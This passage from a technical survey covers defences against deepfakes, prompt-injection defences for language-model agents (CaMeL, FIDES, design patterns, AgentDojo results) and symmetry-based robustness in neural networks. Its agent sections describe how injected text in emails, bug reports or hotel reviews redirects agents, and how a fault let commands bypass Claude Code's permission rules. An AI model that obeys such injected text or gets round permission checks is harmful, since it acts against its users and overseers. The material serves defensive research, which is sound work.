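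Learned detectors therefore also depend on the flaws of current generators, but an engineer can retrain them on the next generator's output without first identifying its flaws. A named cue is easier to explain to a court or a newsroom, but when it stops working, someone has to discover a new one.

### Checks that don't depend on the generator's skill

A check for faked video stays useful longer if a better generator alone cannot defeat it. *Shaking the Fake* (2024) describes an app that shakes the phone during a video call and tests whether the picture blurs in the matching pattern. A faker cannot prepare this blur in advance, but a generator that received the pattern and reacted quickly enough could still reproduce it.

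Cryptographic signatures offer stronger protection, because forging one requires a secret key, however realistic the video is. In an article for the University at Buffalo (2026), Lyu expects the main defence to shift towards signed media and forensic tools that combine several kinds of evidence, and writes that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate". A signed video can still show a faked scene, because a signature only proves who signed the file, and a signing camera can film a screen. Many genuine videos carry no signature, so a missing signature is poor evidence of a fake.

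## Fixed rules on what a language-model agent may do

Beyond video, checks on where data come from can also protect software that has no physics to rely on. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a request and calls tools, such as functions that search a mailbox or send a message. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that the agent does something its user never asked for. No shape or physical law separates these instructions from harmless text. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the model receives the user's request and the untrusted text in one stream.

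Developers can train a model to ignore instructions injected into untrusted text, but defences that rely on training alone have often failed when testers adapted their attacks to them. Even a low failure rate is a problem when the attacker can keep trying. If each injected email independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. Developers can instead assume that the model may be fooled and set rules in advance for how untrusted text can influence the agent's actions.

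### A plan made before the agent reads anything

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's parts. In a simple example from Willison, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. A privileged model, which receives only the user's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder there.
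2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a quarantined model, which reads the email but has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The email came from outside, so both the email and the address are untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a hand-written function that allows or refuses the call. Here, the policy allows emails only to trusted recipients, so the interpreter asks the user about any address it does not already know.

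The labels are necessary because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. Text in the email cannot add a step to the program, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier design, which only separated the two models, did not prevent this.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out how such labels combine. If a program derives z from x and y, then z is trusted only if both x and y are, and

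readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

A policy can then require every recipient of z to be in readers(z). For example, if Ana, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may receive a summary of both.

### An invariant that the software enforces

CaMeL's central invariant concerns the plan. For a request u and any two untrusted texts t and t′,

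plan(u, t) = plan(u, t′).

The privileged model never receives either text, so an attacker can make the two differ by any amount without affecting that model. The texts may still determine which branch of the program runs, but they cannot add a new branch.

The octagon rule depends on the shape of a stop sign, which the car's software doesn't control, so the software has to measure it and can get it wrong. CaMeL's interpreter, by contrast, enforces its invariant itself. It labels every email as untrusted, so it doesn't need an auxiliary detector for malicious ones. The invariant therefore holds as long as the code and the labels are right.

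Mathematical proof can settle part of this. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used software that checks every step of a proof to study agents with fixed plans. Each agent has a reference version, which runs the same plan under the same rules but never obeys untrusted text. Let D be the set of pairs of private values that an attacker can tell apart by choosing what the agent reads. The agent is secure if

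D(agent) ⊆ D(reference).

This definition allows intended disclosures. If a user wants the agent to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, the reference version reveals the calendar too. Dongol proves that an agent meets the definition if, when it first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. Withdrawing the tools any later gives an injection time to use them. The proof assumes that each injection triggers only one call, that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the enforcing software works correctly.

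That last assumption can fail. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, cite a fault from March 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let some commands bypass the user's permission rules. The rules were correct, but the program applied them to only part of each command.

The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents that each ran CaMeL. One agent could pass untrusted text to another, which treated it as a request from its user. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. Giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data reduced the 0.2% to zero.

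### Six ways to restrict an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs for large language model (LLM) agents. They apply the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | What the design fixes |
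|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a list of approved actions and never reads their results |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads untrusted text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only through named variables, and a model without tools reads the contents |
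| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply |

The patterns leave an attacker with different amounts of influence. If an agent uses the map-reduce pattern to search for invoices, an attacker can only get a malicious file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by submitting a real one. If an agent plans its actions before reading the calendar, then emails today's schedule to the user's boss, malicious text in the calendar cannot change the recipient but can change the whole message.

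All six patterns limit what the agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model.

### The cost in completed tasks

The usual test for these defences is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with malicious instructions hidden in some of the data. Reported completion rates for CaMeL vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives 67%, while other summaries give 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

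Tests by Zhou and colleagues help to explain the loss. On AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks, four recent models completed 13 to 17 with CaMeL's policies off and 4 to 6 with them on. Their own system, ELBA, lets an agent read data and then plan further steps under the same restrictions. It completed 14 to 18 tasks without policies and 8 to 10 with them. On this small set, the policies therefore reduced task completion far more than the fixed plan did.

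A fixed plan can still lower an agent's performance on other tasks. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, it lowered task completion on a set of multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models get better at planning. CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found nearly three times as much text going into and out of the models as with an undefended agent.

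AgentDojo has become less useful for measuring how much security policies add. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, all four models resisted all 105 standard attacks on the messaging tasks even without policies. The researchers therefore simulated a worst case in which ELBA's model always obeyed the injected text. Without policies, 16–42% of injections succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded in 2,940 runs, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. This is better evidence for the rules because it does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

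Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates also understate the benefit of fixed rules. The undefended agent in these comparisons acts freely, but a cautious company would require a person to approve each of its consequential actions. With labels, a person needs to approve only the actions that break a policy. On AgentDojo, basic labelling cut the number of approvals by up to a third without reducing task completion. Telling the model about the labels and policies, so that it could plan around them, cut the number further, by up to nearly half.

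### Rules that link risk classifiers

Data-flow rules cannot identify requests that are dangerous in themselves, such as those for instructions on self-harm. Developers use guardrail models to do this, which are classifiers that flag unsafe requests and answers. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) connects several of these classifiers with weighted logical rules, much like the factor graph for road signs. One rule is that instructions for self-harm are a form of self-harm, and another is that self-harm is unsafe.

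Let μ be a list that assigns 0 or 1 to each risk category and to "unsafe", and let pᵢ be the learned probability that item i is 1. The weight of each possible list is

F(μ) = ∏ᵢ ( pᵢμᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − μᵢ) ) · exp( Σⱼ wⱼ·1[μ satisfies rule j] ).

The final probability of "unsafe" is the total weight of the lists that set it to 1, divided by the total weight of all lists. Suppose the classifiers give "self-harm" a probability of 0.8 but "unsafe" only 0.4. Adding a rule that self-harm is unsafe, with a weight of 2, raises the probability of "unsafe" to 0.68.

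Across six test sets, R²-Guard averaged 0.869 out of 1 for separating unsafe text from safe text. The same classifiers without the rules scored 0.816 when the program took the highest risk estimate, and LlamaGuard, a single trained guardrail, scored 0.772. R²-Guard flagged 98.7% of requests altered to evade detection, compared with 74.7% for the classifiers without rules and 61.9% for LlamaGuard.

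The gain under attack is harder to interpret because that test contained only unsafe requests, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%. R²-Guard also flagged more of the unaltered requests, 100% compared with 88.3% for the classifiers without rules, so part of its advantage may come from flagging more text in general. Its rules also resemble the octagon rule more than CaMeL's, since they depend on learned readings that an attacker can influence. If every classifier misses the danger, the rules can't catch it. People also have to write the rules and define the categories.

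### Wrong policies, tired users and permitted harm

Some of these ideas have reached products. Chrome limits which websites an agent can read or change, and Microsoft announced data-flow labels as an experimental feature of its toolkit for building agents in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The labels come from FIDES, a system introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

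In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts public bug reports, and one report contains an instruction to publish a private file. The agent may open the file, but the software labels its contents private. The tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment or asks a person.

The same example shows how hard it is to choose a policy. One passage describes a rule that blocks comments whenever the agent has untrusted text in its context, while the sample policy blocks them when the context contains private data. The first rule would prevent the agent from answering any report it had read, unless a person approved. The second, on its own, would let an attacker's text make the agent post a misleading public comment.

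Labelling mistakes are also easy to make. In Microsoft's system, an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. *SPA* (2026) points out that when each tool has its own policy, the guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules. Some requirements cannot be checked on a single call, such as a rule that every open security incident must eventually be resolved. Nikolaou and colleagues check such rules against the whole plan before it runs.

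When a policy blocks something useful, the usual solution is to ask the user. But people who almost always click "approve" may stop reading the prompts, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this does not prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern safe commands.

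Asking the user fewer, more specific questions would help. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, the user can approve an email that lists ten tasks once instead of approving ten separate actions, although that one decision matters much more. Dongol shows that approving a tool gives weaker protection than approving an exact call. If a user approves sending a reply but not its exact contents, an injected message can use up that approval. Approving the exact message prevents this, but an attacker who can observe when messages are sent may still learn something about private data.

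Information can also leak without breaking a data-flow rule. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover leaks through a program's choice of actions. For example, if a secret number determines how many times an agent repeats a harmless web request, anyone with access to the website's log can learn the number by counting the requests. CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is safe, which may be false if the user has pasted in text from elsewhere.

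The remaining harm comes through actions that the rules permit. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) used the calls listed in AgentDojo to test a program that checks tool calls against policies. The program blocked 523 of 588 harmful goals and allowed every call needed for 91 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The other 65 harmful goals needed only calls that the policies allowed.

An attack can succeed through an action the policy permits, without a suspicious tool. In a test from *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a user asked an agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a false recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but repeated the false recommendation to the user. The policy allowed this because reviews are public. A rule that kept all untrusted reviews from the user would make the agent much less useful for choosing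 a hotel.

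## Symmetries built into a network

CaMeL's plan stays fixed because ordinary software outside the language model enforces the rule. For some invariants, engineers can get a similar guarantee inside a network by arranging its calculations so that no choice of weights can break the rule. These invariants are symmetries, which are changes to an input that have a known effect on the correct answer. Moving a cat ten pixels to the left in a photograph doesn't change the correct label, and rotating a molecule by 90 degrees rotates the forces on its atoms by 90 degrees too.

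Let G be a group of such changes, which means that it contains every combination of its members and the reverse of each one. A network f is equivariant to G if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every change g in G, where g on the right is the matching change to the output. It is invariant to G if f(g·x) = f(x). A program that outlines the cat should be equivariant to shifts, because the outline has to move with the cat. A program that only names the animal should be invariant to them.

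### How a convolution builds in a symmetry

A convolution applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. Take a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, and a filter that adds to each pixel twice the value of its right-hand neighbour. The output is 0, 6, 3, 0, 0, 0. If the input moves one place to the right, so does the output, which becomes 0, 0, 6, 3, 0, 0. The average output is 1.5 in both cases. A stack of convolutions is therefore equivariant to shifts, and averaging over positions at the end makes the network invariant to them, whatever weights it has learned.

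Practical networks only approximate this. Many treat everything beyond the edge of the picture as zeros, which affects objects near the edge. Many also skip positions to save computation. Singla, Ge and colleagues point out in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that exact invariance then holds only for certain shifts. For example, if five layers each keep every second position, the shift has to be a multiple of 32 pixels.

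A group convolution extends the idea to other changes. To build in right-angle rotations, a layer applies each filter in four orientations and keeps all four output maps. When the picture turns by 90 degrees, each map turns and the four maps swap places, so the average over all maps and positions stays the same. For changes of scale, a layer can apply the same filter to several resized copies of the picture and combine the results. Resizing and rotating by other angles require interpolation between pixels, so these symmetries are only approximate in images.

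Like CaMeL's fixed plan, a built-in symmetry needs no auxiliary detector, but the network will obey the symmetry even where it is false.

### When the symmetry is wrong

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways a symmetry can relate to a task. Upside-down digits illustrate each.

- The symmetry is correct for 0, because an upside-down 0 is still a 0.
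- It is incorrect for 6, because an upside-down 6 is a 9.
- It is extrinsic for 4, because an upside-down 4 never occurs in the data.

An incorrect symmetry puts a floor under the error rate. An invariant network must give the same answer to every input in an orbit, which is a set of inputs that the changes in G turn into one another. The best it can do is choose the commonest correct answer in each orbit, so

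error ≥ Σ ( P(orbit) − P(commonest answer in the orbit) ),

where the sum runs over all orbits and P is a share of the data. Suppose that 6s and 9s each make up 10% of the data and that rotation turns every 6 into a 9. Their orbits contain 20% of the data, and the commoner answer covers only half of that, so the network errs on at least 10% of all digits, however large it is and however long it trains. If 6s made up 15% and 9s 5%, the minimum error would be 5%, but the network would have to misread every 9 to achieve it.

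Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked this with a network that was invariant to right-angle rotations and reflections. On printed digits it scored 92.5%, compared with 96.62% for an ordinary convolutional network, and got only 63% of 6s and 76% of 9s right. Its overall score was slightly above the 90% upper bound, probably because a rotated 9 is not quite a 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits it scored 96.15%, compared with 98.21% for the ordinary network. The largest drop was for 2, from 98.62% to 91.84%, because a flipped 2 can look like a 5, which an engineer who had thought only about 6 and 9 would have missed.

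Extrinsic symmetries are harder to judge. If a camera looks at a table from an angle, rotating the photograph gives a picture that the camera could never take. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate how far three toy ducks had turned between two pictures. Networks with an extrinsic rotation symmetry did better than ordinary ones, especially when training examples were scarce. When the researchers changed the labels to make the symmetry incorrect, the symmetric network's accuracy could not exceed 62.5%, and the ordinary network did better.

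The 2023 paper describes a case where an extrinsic symmetry hurt performance. A robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. A network with built-in mirror symmetry can't tell left from right directly, so it had to tell the sides apart by small differences in their shades of grey. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. Wang, Zhu and colleagues leave open how to predict whether an extrinsic symmetry will help.

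In *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) found in experiments on real and simulated data that a wrong symmetry can also make a network's stated confidence less accurate. A network that cannot distinguish 6 from 9 could in principle report 50% confidence for both, so that an operator could send those digits to a person, but its stated confidence may be too inaccurate for that.

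### A correct symmetry can shrink the margin

The bound applies to clean accuracy. Robust accuracy can fall even when the symmetry is entirely correct. Singla and colleagues show this with two pictures, one of a white dot on a grey background and the other of a black dot in the same place. Let grey be 0, white 1 and black −1. A linear classifier multiplies each of the d pixels by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the weight vector has length 1, the margin is the gap between the totals for the two classes.

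A classifier that is free to use position puts all its weight on the dot's pixel. The totals are 1 and −1, so the margin is 2. A shift-invariant classifier has to be right wherever the dot is, with pixels that leave one edge reappearing at the opposite edge. For any weights w, the average total over all shifts of a picture x is

(Σ wᵢ)(Σ xᵢ) / d,

which depends on the picture only through its average brightness. The best choice is therefore to give every pixel the same weight, 1/√d, and the margin is 2/√d. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, √d is 28, so the margin is 2/28, or about 0.07. An attacker who darkens every pixel by just over 1/784, or 0.0013, turns the white dot into a "black" one as far as the classifier is concerned, although nobody could see the difference.

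The comparison makes the classifier that uses position look better than it is, because that classifier fails as soon as the dot moves. In Singla and colleagues' tests, fully connected networks, which have separate weights for each position, gave the same answer after a random shift only 16–21% of the time, so an attacker who could shift the picture would easily fool them.

Shift invariance does not force the margin to be this small, either. A nonlinear rule could compare how far the brightest pixel is above grey with how far the darkest is below it. This rule is also shift-invariant, but an attacker would have to lower the white dot to 0.5 and another pixel to −0.5 to defeat it, a change of length 0.71. That is about twenty times the 1/28 needed against the linear classifier. The weakness therefore comes from combining invariance with averaging, which is a common combination. Singla and colleagues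 prove that, under certain assumptions, a very wide convolutional network that averages over positions has the same linear boundary between the two dots, and a real network that they trained was about as fragile.

### Shift invariance on real images

The paper's clearest experiment on real data used handwritten digits and a set of networks that differed only in how far the filters could slide past the edge of the picture. The fully connected network at one extreme gave the same answer after 18% of random shifts, compared with 98% for the network at the other extreme. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to PGD attacks. Fully connected networks were also more robust than shift-invariant ones on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, although their clean accuracy was similar.

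On harder images, networks with higher clean accuracy tended to be less robust. Modern convolutional networks read photographed house numbers more accurately than fully connected ones, but did worse under strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet, an older design that is much less shift-invariant, had lower clean accuracy than newer convolutional networks, but its accuracy fell more slowly as the attacks grew stronger. AlexNet was also unusually robust on ImageNet, as were vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches and have no built-in shift invariance. These networks differ in many ways besides shift invariance, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than the digit experiment.

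Singla and colleagues also constructed a case where invariance helped. When the classes consisted of waves of different frequencies, an attacker needed an average change of 0.129 to fool a fully connected network and 0.272 to fool a shift-invariant one. When each class consisted of 50 random patterns, the figures were 0.113 and 0.033. A shifted wave is a combination of waves already in its class, so shifting adds nothing new that the network must separate from the other class. Shifted copies of random patterns spread out in every direction and come closer to the other class. An engineer could therefore check whether the transformed copies of one class come close to those of another, although this is hard to measure for photographs.

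### A study that found the opposite

In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report large gains in robustness from rotation- and scale-equivariant layers, without adversarial training. They replaced the first layer of an ordinary convolutional network with parallel branches and tested the resulting networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added blur, fog, noise and other disturbances. The attacks were PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step in the direction that raises the loss. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD.

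| First layer | Changes up to 0.01 | Changes up to 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution only | 2.49% | Below 1% |
| With scale branch | 21.34% | 1.38% |
| With rotation branch | 24.72% | 3.81% |
| With both branches | 29.62% | 6.04% |

If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about a third of the usual limit of 8/255. In another test, with changes up to 0.03, close to that limit, a ten-layer network in which every convolution was rotation-equivariant reached 52.37% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network with adversarial training reached 54.0%.

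Almost matching adversarial training without its extra computation would be remarkable. But the attacks were not adaptive, so misleading gradients could explain part of the result. Running AutoAttack on these networks would be a good first check because it needs little computation.

The results on CIFAR-10C also make the network with both branches look undependable, since it was the best on a closely related set of images but did worse here than the ordinary network. Under attacks of up to 0.01 on the disturbed images, it averaged 2.95%, compared with 7.28% for the ordinary network and 13.59% for the network with only the rotation branch.

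The paper's theory also does not fully explain the gains. One theorem shows that a rotation-equivariant network is equally sensitive to small changes in a picture and in its rotated copy, but the network could still be fragile on both. Wang, Uddin and colleagues note that such networks remain susceptible to changes that do not follow the symmetry, and an attacker who can adjust 3,072 colour values can make many such changes.

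The benefit of building in a symmetry is easier to accept when the attacker applies the same transformation to the input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* cites evidence that rotation-equivariant networks are much less vulnerable to geometric attacks. This follows almost directly from the definition, because rotating the input of an exactly invariant network cannot change its output.

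### Certificates that cover every symmetric copy

A built-in symmetry can also extend a guarantee that a defender already has. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, start from the observation that ordinary distances make little sense for some data. A graph is a network of nodes joined by edges, and renumbering the nodes changes many entries in its table of connections without changing the graph. They therefore measure the distance between two inputs after lining them up as well as possible:

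d̂(x, x′) = min over g in G of d(x, g·x′).

The distance between two graphs is the number of edge additions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. Computing it exactly is intractable for large graphs in general, so checking every input within a given distance seems infeasible.

An equivariant model avoids the problem. Its output for a transformed input g·x′ should differ from its output for x′ only by the matching change, so the right test is to undo that change and compare the result with f(x). Equivariance gives

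g⁻¹·f(g·x′) = g⁻¹·g·f(x′) = f(x′).

Because the network gives the same output for an input and its symmetric copies, a certificate for small changes to x also covers every symmetric copy of the changed inputs, without further calculation. For example, a cloud of 1,000 points, such as a laser scan, can be listed in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ different orders. If the network ignores order, a certificate for one order holds for all of them.

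If the certificate comes from randomized smoothing, the noise and the vote must preserve the symmetry too. Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction preserves rotational symmetry. Schuchardt and colleagues used it to certify two classifiers of point clouds, both with over 80% accuracy on 40 kinds of object. They also certified a network that predicts the forces on atoms in eight molecules. The guaranteed limits on changes in its predictions were 2 to 13 times smaller than its average errors, but only for total displacements of up to two femtometres, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the length of a chemical bond.

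The method requires knowing in advance that the symmetry is correct. For a rotation-invariant digit classifier, the certificate would guarantee that a 6 and its upside-down copy get the same label, which is the mistake that the error bound describes.

### Learning a symmetry from data

Engineers can also leave the symmetry out of the network and train on shifted or rotated copies of the examples, which is called data augmentation. Networks can learn much of the symmetry this way. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured how far the outputs of hundreds of trained vision models departed from equivariance under very small transformations. Vision transformers were often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks, even though convolutional networks have the symmetry partly built in.

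Singla and colleagues' figures suggest the opposite order. Their two vision transformers kept the same label after 78% and 84% of random shifts, and two comparable convolutional networks did so after 87% and 88%. The measures differ, since a network may respond smoothly to a tiny shift and still change its label after a larger one. By either measure, the learned symmetry is approximate, so it cannot support Schuchardt and colleagues' certificate, which requires the equation to hold for every input.

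An approximate symmetry may be enough for accuracy. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with one that was equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections in three dimensions. Both were trained to predict how simulated rigid objects move and collide. The equivariant network did much better with little data, but augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary network could go through the examples thousands of times.

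Augmentation did not close the gap in computation. With unlimited data, the best achievable test losses for C arithmetic operations were approximately

1.03 / C^0.268 for the ordinary network and 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant network's loss was about half the ordinary network's. By the first formula, the ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. When extrapolated, the two curves meet near 10²⁷ operations, but the exponents are too uncertain to show whether the losses would ever be equal. Operation counts also don't measure how efficiently hardware runs each network, and ordinary transformers are easier to run efficiently.

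### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that methods with built-in human knowledge tend to lose in the long run to general methods that exploit more computation. His argument suggests that a large enough network will learn whatever symmetry it needs. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 program for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, is a prominent example. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit in an equivariant architecture and relied on augmentation instead.

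One reply is that successful general methods contain symmetries too. Brehmer and colleagues' ordinary transformer treats its inputs as an unordered set, which makes it equivariant to reordering them. The researchers also constrained both networks to move each object rigidly, which substantially improved accuracy. Designers are therefore often choosing which symmetries to build in and how many.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, challenge the lesson more directly. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and forces, a task that otherwise requires slow quantum calculations. The loss fell in proportion to C^−γ, with a different exponent γ for each kind.

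| Network | Treatment of rotations | γ | Fall in loss with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | Nothing built in | 0.142 | 28% |
| MC-EGNN | Equivariant, using vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Equivariant, using more detailed geometric quantities | 0.403 | 60% |

On these figures, the advantage of the more structured networks grows with scale, contrary to the bitter lesson. The table does not isolate the effect of symmetry, because the networks differ in other ways. GemNet-OC, for instance, considers up to four atoms at a time. The unconstrained network's exponent is more telling, because neither augmentation nor a penalty for breaking the symmetry improved it. The experiments were fairly small, however, since each model had to fit on a single graphics processor.

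Other recent work on the same task supports leaving the symmetry out. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) trains a general-purpose transformer with an extra objective that encourages equivariance, and reports that it can serve as the basis for interatomic potentials. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) finds that networks without built-in rotational symmetry can match the accuracy and speed of the best equivariant ones on large datasets. They need more passes through the data, but each pass takes less compute. This is strong evidence that built-in rotational symmetry isn't necessary for high accuracy, even if the fitted curves of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh suggest that networks with it should eventually perform better.

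The 2026 paper reports less encouraging results for dropping another physical rule, conservation of energy. Some networks predict forces directly instead of deriving them from a predicted energy. This is faster, but a simulated molecule can then gain energy from nowhere. These networks often did worse in practical use than networks that conserved energy, even when their test accuracy was equal or better.

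These scaling studies compared average errors on ordinary inputs and did not measure robustness to attack. A network with a small average error can still break the symmetry badly on a few inputs that an attacker would look for. A defender who needs an exact symmetry can sometimes add it to an unconstrained network afterwards. Averaging the network's scores over the four right-angle rotations of a picture makes the result exactly invariant to those rotations, but takes four times the computation. Averaging over every possible order of the 1,000 points in a laser scan is infeasible, so the symmetry has to come from the network's design or from a preliminary step that puts the points in a standard order.

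## Inputs that change the true answer but keep the rule satisfied

A network with built-in rotation symmetry classifies an upside-down 6 as a 6, although the correct answer is now 9. Other defences can fail in the same way if they treat some kind of change as harmless, because the model will ignore that change even when it alters the true answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defined the resulting inputs as invariance-based adversarial examples. In the usual kind of attack, the model's answer changes although the true answer stays the same.

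*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines both failures in the same notation. The model is f, x is an input it classifies correctly, x* is the altered version of x, and O is the true answer, meaning the one people would give.

| | Usual adversarial example | Invariance-based adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
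| Size of change | ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε | ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε |
| Model's answer | f(x*) ≠ f(x) | f(x*) = f(x) |
| True answer | O(x*) = O(x), by assumption | O(x*) ≠ O(x), and x* still belongs to a class |

A model can be useless even if no attack can change its answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that outputs the same class for every input and is therefore wrong whenever the true class is different.

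The second example is a classifier that has to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It ignores ten of the coordinates but still gets nearly 100% of ordinary test points right. If an inner point has zeros in those ten coordinates, a change of length 0.83 in them moves it to a distance of √(1 + 0.83²), or about 1.3, from the centre. The point now belongs to the outer sphere, but the classifier still outputs "inner". The usual attacks, which keep a point on its own sphere, work only on outer points, so a tester who tried only those attacks on inner points would find nothing wrong.

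### A limit that is too large and too small at once

The problem starts with using pixel distance to define a small change. Pixel distance does not fully match human judgement, because it can place an input from another class closer to x than one from the same class. Tramèr and colleagues show a scanned 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 pixels change. Suppose that moving the 3 sideways by one pixel changes 60 pixels. A model robust only to changes of up to 19 pixels is too sensitive, since it may still misread the shifted 3. If the model is robust to changes of up to 60, it has to call the 5 a 3, so it is too insensitive. With any limit from 20 to 59, both mistakes are possible.

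Photographs have the same problem. In one example, painting a pineapple over a goldfinch changes the image by an ℓ₂ length of 19, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A model should react to the first change and ignore the second, but any limit on length allows both or neither.

### Digits that people read differently

To measure the effect, Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits until people read them as different digits. Their program slightly rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits and picked the result closest to the original. It then moved each pixel of the original towards that image by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another version changed only a few pixels, but by any amount. It grouped the differences between the two images into clusters and kept only those needed to make a convincing new digit, about 26 pixels on average.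 One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Successful |
|---|---|
| A few pixels, automatic | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
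| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

Robust networks were worse than an ordinary one at classifying digits whose true class had changed. When a few pixels had been changed, the ordinary network matched people's labels on 80% of these digits, and five robust models matched them on 27% to 58%. For automatic changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the ordinary network matched 51% and the robust models 8% to 27%. Some of these models had been designed to resist other kinds of change, but the researchers also trained a series of networks that differed only in the size of the attacks used in training, and those trained on larger attacks matched people's labels less often.

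### A valid certificate for the wrong property

One network was mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the original, correct label for at least 87% of the test digits under any attack that changed no pixel by more than 0.4. Yet it agreed with people on only 60% of the automatically altered digits (63% in the paper's detailed results) and 12% of those altered by hand. A program that always repeated the original label would have done about as well, because people gave a new label to 37% of the first set and 88% of the second.

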